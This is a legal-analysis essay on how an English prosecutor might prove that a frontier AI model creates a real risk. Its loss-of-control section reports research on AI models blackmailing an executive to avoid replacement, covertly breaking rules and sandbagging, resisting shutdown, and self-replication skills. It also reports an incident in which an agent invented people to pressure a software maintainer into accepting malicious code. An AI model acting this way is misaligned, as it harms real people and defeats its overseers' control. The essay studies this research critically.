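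She would also have to test the model in the form the public could use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, to the public, rather than the version without them. HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic would redirect many biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to an older model. If the London company had similar protections, a trial with them switched off would overstate what its customers could get, though it is uncertain by how much. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but they were using 2025 models and judging for themselves. If the company had published the model's weights, people could remove the safeguards from their own copies, so a test without them would be fair.

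## Experiments on loss of control as evidence

An uplift trial can't measure loss-of-control risk, because no person in that scenario is trying to cause the harm. Researchers therefore have no would-be attackers to imitate and no human success rates to compare. An inspector who feared that the London company's model could escape its operators would need experiments showing that the model both could and would act against them.

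### Ability and tendency

Researchers can test an ability by telling a model to do something and seeing whether it succeeds. This doesn't work for a tendency to misbehave, because a model that misbehaves on request has only followed instructions. To measure a tendency, researchers have to give the model a different task in which misbehaviour would help, and count how often it misbehaves. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) want the field to test abilities and tendencies separately, because nobody knows whether they increase together as models improve.

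Showing that loss of control is a real risk requires evidence both that a model can escape its operators' control and that it tends to resist them. If a model could escape but always obeys its operators, they can tell it to stop, and the remaining danger is misuse by a criminal who gives it orders. If a model tends to resist its operators but does it badly, they will probably catch it.

### The separate skills of self-replication

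The best-known tests of ability concern self-replication, in which a model copies itself to outside computers. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills this would take, including obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it and keeping that copy running.

On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, AISI found that success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. But the tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and the models did better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

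An average score can hide this weakness. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of two early stages and 30% of the time at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four in a row is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 7%

A real attempt would also have to go unnoticed throughout.

These tests are more useful to the defence than to the prosecution. AISI explains that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all may still be unable to. A developer whose model fails the later stages therefore has good evidence of safety, while a prosecutor whose expert reports a perfect score still has to prove that the model could combine those tasks to replicate. The 2025 scores are also too old to be much use to a jury in judging a model released in March 2026, which would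 probably do better.

Even a perfect score on a test of self-replication would not show that a model would try to replicate. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Among experiments on tendency, a jury is most likely to have heard of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email account, usually with a business goal to pursue. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed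 both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail almost disappeared. Instructions forbidding such conduct made it rarer but did not end it.

Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. It also acknowledged that the scenario left the model few other options and put the important facts unusually close together, which might have made blackmail the obvious next move.

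A model might also have treated the scenario as a story. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was in a test. But the researchers did not randomly assign what the model believed, and a model's account of its own reasoning is not always accurate, so the comparison can't prove that believing the situation was real made the model more likely to blackmail.

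In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across more than 180 test environments. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After the models were trained to reason about rules against such conduct, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

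The trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when researchers increased this awareness in their reasoning, and more when researchers reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the training had worked partly by making the models better at recognising tests. OpenAI added that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start scheming in a seriously harmful way.

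If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a developer can't rely much on its good behaviour in tests. The prosecutor still can't tell the jury how badly it behaves elsewhere, since nobody has measured that. The training itself might be more useful to her. When nobody has been hurt, *Chargot* probably requires her to say what the company failed to do, and the training is a published precaution she could cite if the London company didn't try it.

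### What went wrong with the chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at AISI, think research on AI scheming has been repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Several teams at that time believed they had taught apes to use language, and a chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

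One of their complaints is about anecdotes. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 pretended to be blind to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. They less often mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. Even an accurate anecdote may mislead. A tennis player who calls one good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and we need to see whether it keeps happening to tell which.

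Critics also object that some of these experiments lack comparisons. Nobody would be alarmed if researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another was better, and it wavered between them. Some shutdown experiments likewise give a model two conflicting instructions, but the result sounds sinister, mainly because of the story around it. The blackmail study is open to a similar objection, since the researchers had closed off the model's other ways of reaching its goal.

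The remaining complaints are that researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming, and that they describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when the evidence shows only what the models did. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone after the performance.

In court, the objection to talk of intentions would harm the prosecution least. Section 3 doesn't require a hazard to have a state of mind, and the hazard in the Science Museum case was bacteria in cooling towers. The inspector can describe what the model did without saying what it intended. The objection that the evidence is anecdotal is more serious, but she has to prove only a possibility of danger, so a well-documented event that other researchers can reproduce may be enough.

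The contrived scenarios are the hardest part of this evidence to defend. An expert could answer that engineers test cars by crashing them into concrete walls, and that an artificial test is useful if its conditions can occur in real life. Companies do give agents access to email and replace old models. But car makers know roughly how a test crash compares with a real one, whereas nobody knows how often an agent would encounter all the conditions of the blackmail scenario at once.

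Some later work answers part of the criticism. Apollo and OpenAI used many scenarios and compared the same models before and after training. *SchemeArena* (2026) comes closer to the design that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It varies the conditions of a scenario one factor at a time, and separates what agents do of their own accord from what they can do with guidance. But it tests older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and uses another model to simulate their tools' responses. A defence expert could therefore accept its method and still argue that the jury can learn little from it about a 2026 model using real systems.

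### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The best answer to the charge that such experiments are contrived came by accident from AISI, the institute where the critics had worked. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

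| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. He refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

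Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but someone arguing that the risk is real shouldn't present that as the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The result resembles one long anecdote and a few shorter ones. Its strength as evidence is that no researcher wrote the deception into the scenario.

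A sceptic could object to the test conditions. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, notes that AISI itself identified five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards and the lack of any explicit rule about what the agents could do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could finish only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had accidentally closed off the other options, as Anthropic did deliberately in its blackmail study. But AISI says the mistake can't explain everything, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it.

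AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real, which matters for predicting what it would do elsewhere. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that one of Anthropic's models stopped during a different test when it recognised that it was on the open internet. What the agent believed made no difference to the maintainer, though, because an agent can harm real people even if it thinks they are part of a test.

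The company would stress that the public could not use these models in this form. That answers a charge about releasing a model well, but not a charge about testing one, because a developer's own tests are clearly part of its undertaking and it controls the computers, the internet connection and the filters. If the London company had run a similar test in its own offices, the inspector would find it easier to connect the danger to the company than in a case about what its customers did.

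### From an unsanctioned act to a catastrophe

A court could accept most of this as evidence of what happened. The logs exist, other people received the messages, and the maintainer could testify that he rejected the code. A jury could be sure that a frontier model had deceived people, or tried to, while pursuing a task that didn't call for deception. But the jury would have only an expert's argument that a model could cause mass death and prevent anyone from stopping it.

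The argument has three parts. Let *t* be the chance that a model seriously acts against its operators during the period of the charge, *e* the chance that it then gets beyond their power to stop it, and *d* the chance that mass death follows if it does. The chance of catastrophe by this route is

*p* = *t* × *e* × *d*

The July runs suggest that *t* could be high for some models under some conditions. With *e* and *d* at 1% each, *p* would be only one in 10,000 even if *t* were 100%. Those 1% values are arbitrary, which is a problem for the prosecutor. The component tests give her only a rough idea of *e*, and no experiment has measured *d*.

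The step is weakest at *e*. Once AISI's staff saw the alert on 28 July, they ended every run within an hour. The agents had not tried to break out of the isolated systems they were running on. No experiment has shown a model continuing to evade competent people trying to shut it down, and in AISI's 2025 tests the models did worst at the stages this would require. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI noticed it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the tests as they ran. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

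Experts can also misunderstand each other because they use "loss of control" to mean different things. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel applies the term when humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says significant events of this kind are already happening. AISI failed to constrain its agents for three days, so he could defend describing the July runs that way. But if he used the phrase in the witness box, the defence should ask whether he meant a system people stopped late or one they could not stop at all.

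An expert for the prosecution would probably rely on the instrumental convergence argument. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable agent with a harmless task may still have a reason to seek resources and prevent interruption. Some experimental evidence supports this. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which models sometimes blocked their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems, even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. They would want to rule out simple confusion between conflicting instructions before calling that resistance.

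In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who fears a takeover, argues that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But he thinks it lacked two main escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. These omissions are large because an agent that cheats to finish a task has less reason to continue once the task is over, whereas one that wanted lasting control would have a reason to hide and try again. Christiano expects both escalations to appear as models improve, and he may be right, but that is a prediction about later models.

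AISI's leadership has a similar worry about later models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports a letter in which AISI told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. AISI also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A minister could reasonably act on that, but a prosecutor who offered it as proof that the London company's model was dangerous would repeat the mistake from *Cannings*.

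She might do better to allege a smaller risk. Section 3 covers any risk to health or safety, and an agent that broke into a hospital's computers while looking for the answer to a test could injure patients in the hour before anyone stopped it. To prove that this risk was real, she would need evidence that the company's agents could reach and damage such a system, but not that they could copy themselves, hide or resist being shut down. The jury could convict without deciding whether an irreversible catastrophe was possible.

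## Expert forecasts as evidence

No experiment has measured how likely a frontier model is to cause mass death, but researchers have asked thousands of experts to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a survey published in September 2026, about half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The prosecutor in the London company's case would want the jury to hear that figure, and the defence would ask what it is evidence of.

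### Surveys, Delphi rounds and tournaments

The simplest method is a survey, in which many people answer the same question once without seeing each other's answers. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it sent its latest questionnaire to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

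In a Delphi study, the same experts answer several times. After each round they see everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and can change their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with somebody eminent, and people who misread a question can correct themselves. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report on a three-round Delphi study held between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

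A forecasting tournament rewards people for accuracy, so the organisers have to wait for the outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made their own forecasts, then spent months exchanging arguments and revising. FRI has also run surveys, including one of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025).

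| Study | Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| FRI's biorisk study | Published 2025 | People cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000, in 2028 | Expert median 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gain certain abilities |
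| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | AI used for weapons or cyberattacks does catastrophic harm by 2030 | Mean 21% |

These studies asked about different events, so the table doesn't give a range of estimates for one risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and injured nobody would qualify, but section 3 of the 1974 Act would not cover it. The experts gave one estimate for all these kinds of harm together, so a prosecutor who presented the 21% as a chance of mass death would be wrong.

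Adding the study's results together would be another mistake. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because nobody estimated the combined chance, and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 10%.

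### What a median hides

A median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how far apart the others are. According to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, so nearly half gave less, and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A barrister who told the jury that "experts put the risk at 10%" would hide the disagreement the jury has to resolve.

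The choice of average also matters. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, the ordinary mean is about 13%, and the geometric mean is about 3%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean because it gives less weight to very high answers, but here it is less than a quarter of the ordinary mean. To pool forecasts of when something will happen, analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then decide how to combine the curves, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains.

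Wording can have a larger effect than either. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the pooled answers reached a 50% chance in 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and those answers reached 50% only in 2098. The questions sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

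The company's expert would also ask about the people who didn't reply. With a 10% response rate, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Those limits assume that everyone who didn't reply holds the same view, which is very unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also argues that critics underestimate how robust the organization's survey method is. But nobody can be sure which way the sample leans. Researchers who are excited about AI may be more willing to answer, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Saeri and colleagues suspect that their own volunteers were unusually worried.

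Forecasts also vary by employer. AI Impacts thinks its survey reached too few people at frontier companies, which publish less research than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than researchers at frontier companies. A survey with more company researchers might therefore have produced a higher figure, though critics would say that these researchers have an interest in believing their products are powerful.

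### A forecast about biological weapons

FRI's biorisk study comes closest to the inspector's allegation of misuse. FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary posted on a forum, reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained those abilities. One of the abilities was matching a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

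The two medians don't prove that experts think such models make an epidemic five times as likely, because a different expert may be in the middle each time. Suppose three experts put today's chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.5%. When asked to assume that models gain the ability, the first and third keep their answers and the second raises hers to 2%. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, although two of the three think the models make no difference. A larger share of FRI's experts may well have raised their estimates, but the prosecutor should check the individual answers before making the fivefold claim to a jury.

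She would also have to prove that the London company's model had the abilities in the question. Even then, the forecast covers everyone in the world using any model in 2028, while the charge covers one model for six months of 2026. People would also face the original 0.3% risk without those abilities, so only the increase could count against AI developers.

The study may be more useful to her at the second stage, when the company has to show that it could not reasonably have done more. The experts thought that safeguards on models, combined with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the annual risk back down to about 0.4%. The model safeguards include making models harder to trick into answering dangerous questions and limiting the spread of models with published weights, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. The company would answer that it doesn't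 control the firms that sell DNA. The 0.4% estimate is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much the company could have achieved alone.

### The case against these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the company might call as witnesses, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of justifying a probability and concluded that none works for this risk.

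One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because it has records of thousands of comparable drivers, who form a reference class. People disagree about which reference class advanced AI belongs to. The risk looks small if AI belongs with earlier inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, and much larger if it belongs with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

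Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though this has never happened, because they understand the physics and can count the asteroids. Researchers have no comparable theory of what AI systems will do as they become more capable, so forecasts depend on the forecaster's judgement. That judgement deserves trust if she has been right about similar questions before, but nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting probabilities as guesses made to look precise.

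Their first objection is weaker for biological weapons than for loss of control. People have tried to use biological weapons before, so a forecaster has some cases to start from, whereas there has been no catastrophe in which an AI system escaped human control. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical attacks with expert estimates to work out how much a given test result should raise the estimated risk. The choice of cases is debatable, but a witness can defend it, and the jury can see which part of the estimate comes from history and which from judgement.

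If the criticism is right, an estimate of 0.1% is as unfounded as one of 10%, so the company couldn't rely on Narayanan and Kapoor and then offer the superforecasters' 0.38% as proof of safety. But at the first stage the company doesn't have to prove that the risk was low, so it may not need that figure. Agreement that nobody knows the probability would help the defence, unless the prosecutor can prove by other means that the harm is possible.

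### How good the forecasters have been

Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions. In September 2025 FRI published a check of the forecasts from its 2022 tournament that could be scored by then. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models reached that standard in July 2025. A model also passed the virology test years before most of FRI's participants expected.

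It seems reasonable that someone who thought in 2022 that dangerous abilities were decades away should have revised that view by 2026, and perhaps raised a low estimate of catastrophe too. But FRI found no clear relationship between how accurate forecasters had been and how much they worried about catastrophe, so their record doesn't show that the more worried forecasters have better judgement. A forecaster can also be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics competition and right that people will cope with the consequences.

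Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to catastrophes, because forecasters get so little feedback on them. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. After ten years without one, the relative support for the lower estimate is

(0.999 / 0.99)^10 ≈ 1.09

The two forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of ten, but ten years without a catastrophe are only 9% more likely if the lower estimate is right. It would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A forecasting tournament can show within a few years who is good at predicting test scores, but it can't settle this dispute before a trial.

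*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how FRI is building a longer record of forecasts through monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others about AI's abilities and effects. The surveys could show which experts understand the technology best, and a court might reasonably give more weight to an expert who had predicted its progress well. But that expert's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe would still go beyond any of the predictions FRI had scored.

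### Harms that nobody has thought of

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an event only after somebody has described it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the main obstacle to measuring catastrophic AI risk. Regulators testing a new medicine know that it might damage the liver, so they only need to find out how often it does. But some of the worst harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined, in which case experts' forecasts would omit them.

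Insurers often model total losses over a period as

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*

where *N* is the number of disasters and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. To use this formula, an analyst has to estimate how often disasters happen and how large the losses will be. Carpenter and colleagues point out that she can't do the second without some idea of what might go wrong. Relying on past disasters would leave out everything that hasn't happened yet.

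Under one proposal, one group would write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The groups would be separate because somebody who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may be a poor judge of how likely it is. Repeating the exercise would gradually extend the list of known dangers. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta.

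This method would suit a prosecutor better than a survey would. When nobody has been hurt, *Chargot* requires her to identify the particular risk, so she can't charge the company with creating dangers that nobody has thought of. A detailed scenario gives the jury something definite to consider and the defence specific steps to attack. It can also mislead, because added detail makes a story seem more likely, even though each extra step makes it less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would also apply to the underwriters' figures, since underwriters have no record of pricing AI catastrophes correctly.

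### Who would answer for the number

A jury can't see a survey's median forecast tested by cross-examination. The researcher who ran the survey could explain how she chose the sample, but she may know little about whether the London company's model could escape its operators. The people who answered might know more, but most are anonymous, and nobody can ask them what they meant by 10%. They also had no duty to the court, as an expert witness does, to be objective and give reasons.

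The Delphi study partly solves this problem. Participants wrote down reasons for their ratings, and many are named as co-authors of the paper, although their individual answers remain anonymous. The prosecutor could call one of them as a witness. But the jury would then be assessing that witness's own reasons, and the agreement of the other 271 participants would add weight only to the extent that she could explain and defend it.

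She could not assume that the others had reached their views independently either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The models' headline answer matched the human median in the latest survey. The models may have absorbed the figure from text about AI risk, and people can do the same. If a thousand researchers have read the same few arguments, their answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations.

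Better-known forecasters can testify in person, but their own caveats can weaken their evidence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which defence counsel could readily use to challenge his figure. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave a chance above 10% for the same period, but Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he called this a personal view and said that the risk from current models remained low. On a charge about a model released in March 2026, his remark about current models might help the company more than his estimate would help the prosecution.

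### Whether a survey is hearsay

In English criminal law, hearsay is roughly a statement made outside the witness box that a party uses to prove that it is true. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, this includes statements of opinion. If the prosecutor offered AI Impacts' survey to prove that AI could kill people, the answers would probably be hearsay, and she would need an exception. The court can admit hearsay in the interests of justice, but a judge might hesitate to admit anonymous opinions on the central question in the trial.

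A more promising exception lets an expert draw on the body of expertise in her field. In *R v Abadom* (1983), a scientist gave evidence that glass on a robbery suspect's shoes matched a broken window. He relied on Home Office statistics showing that only 4% of the samples analysed bent light to the same degree. He hadn't collected the figures himself, but the Court of Appeal held that he could use them. An AI expert could try to cite a survey in the same way, which would also help her meet her duty to summarise the range of opinion. But unlike the Home Office's measurements of glass, the AI Impacts survey is direct evidence only of what researchers believe, and indirect evidence about AI.

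American courts draw a similar distinction. Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert can rely on inadmissible material if others in her field reasonably would. The party calling her can show that material to the jury only if its value in helping them assess her opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. Judges often admit surveys in trade mark cases because consumers' beliefs are part of the dispute. In a prosecution of an AI developer, researchers' beliefs would matter mainly as evidence of whether people in the field could foresee the danger.

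The survey raises less of a hearsay problem if the prosecutor uses it only to show that the company had warning, because the warning counts even if the researchers were mistaken. But AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, about six months after the London company released its model. She would do better with AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,778 researchers, and FRI's biorisk study, both of which were public before the release.

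A survey can also help with the fourth indicator in *Porter*, whether responsible people had been concerned. The evidence on that point is stronger for misuse. Portfolio reports that around 70% of AI Impacts' respondents thought dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The defence could reply with a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, although people can take a danger seriously even if it is not their main concern.

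Support for regulation is weaker evidence still. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They might want that because they think catastrophe is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but not worth risking, and a jury can't tell which.

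The extinction question has the same weakness. One researcher might be sure that AI systems can escape human control, but think people have a 90% chance of preventing it. Another might think there is only a 10% chance that the danger exists, but that if it does, nobody will survive. Both would answer 10%, but only the second doubts *w*, in the notation used earlier. Under the existing cases, a juror who shared the first researcher's view could be sure of a real risk, while one who shared the second's would have to acquit. Survey designers could ask about the two doubts separately, and the answers would be more useful to a court than another median.

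## How small a chance can count when the harm is very large

FRI's experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. Suppose the jury accepts that the London company's model has those abilities and that the increase of 1.2 percentage points is about right. The company could still call that a small chance, and the prosecutor would reply that no chance is small when 100,000 people could die. Courts and regulators have often weighed the size of a harm against its improbability, but usually to decide what precautions somebody owed. Under *Porter*, the prosecutor has to prove a real risk before the question of precautions arises.

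### A cricket ball and a harbour fire

In August 1947 a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club in Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing outside her house nearly 100 yards away. The club had played there since about 1864, and balls had left the ground perhaps six times in about 30 years. Stone sued for negligence, but the House of Lords rejected her claim in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Lord Porter, one of the judges, accepted that the club knew a ball might hit somebody. But he thought a remote possibility of injury was not enough for negligence, because some risk is "an ordinary incident of life".

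Lord Reid added that the likely seriousness of an injury mattered as well as the chance of it happening. The House of Lords had applied the same idea a few months earlier in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, holding that an employer should have given goggles to a one-eyed garage worker, even if it had no duty to give them to his colleagues. A splinter was no more likely to hit his eye than theirs, but it could leave him blind.

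Lord Reid returned to the cricket ball in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia. Engineers on the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Furnace oil on water is very hard to light, but two days later a piece of hot metal probably fell on something flammable floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged two ships.

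Lord Reid said that a risk is not real if it is so far-fetched that no reasonable person would pay any attention to it. The danger from the cricket ball was real, but so small that the club could reasonably do nothing about it. He added that a reasonable person ignores even a tiny real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because the spill was an offence and a waste of money, and he could have stopped it at once. The ships' owners therefore won.

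*Bolton* is therefore mainly a decision about precautions, while *Wagon Mound (No 2)* covers both whether a risk is real and whether it can be left alone, and separates the two questions much as the 1974 Act does. A far-fetched possibility is not a risk, and a small but real risk can be left alone only after somebody has compared it with the cost of removing it. Under section 40, the company would have to justify that comparison. *Bolton* would be little help to the London company if it had left out a cheap safeguard. But both cases were civil claims brought after the damage, so they don't settle what "risk" means in a prosecution.

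Severity can still affect the first stage. Under *Chargot* a risk is material if a reasonable person would guard against it, and people guard against a one in 1,000 chance of death when they would ignore the same chance of a bruise. Once the jury is sure that a harm could happen, the harm's severity can help to show that the risk is more than trivial. But severity is not evidence that the harm could happen, since a virus's potential to kill millions does not make a model more likely to help somebody make it.

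### Mergers and benzene

American securities law has an explicit rule for weighing how likely an event is against how large it would be. A company called Basic Incorporated publicly denied that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime complained that the denials had kept the price down. In *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when merger talks are material, meaning important enough to investors that a company must not mislead them about the talks. It held that this depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes this as multiplying one by the other. Being bought is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so even early talks may be material.

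The prosecutor would want to use that rule, but *Basic* concerns what a company may tell investors, not whether it has endangered anybody or what precautions it owes. The talks had also certainly taken place, so *w*, in the earlier notation, was close to 100%, and the court was weighing only *a*, the chance that the talks would lead to a merger. With a frontier model, the experts dispute *w* as well.

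The Supreme Court's benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980), is closer to *Porter*. Benzene causes leukaemia in people who breathe enough of it. The American workplace regulator, OSHA, had cut the limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, on the assumption that no level was safe. The court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, said OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not presented a significant risk.

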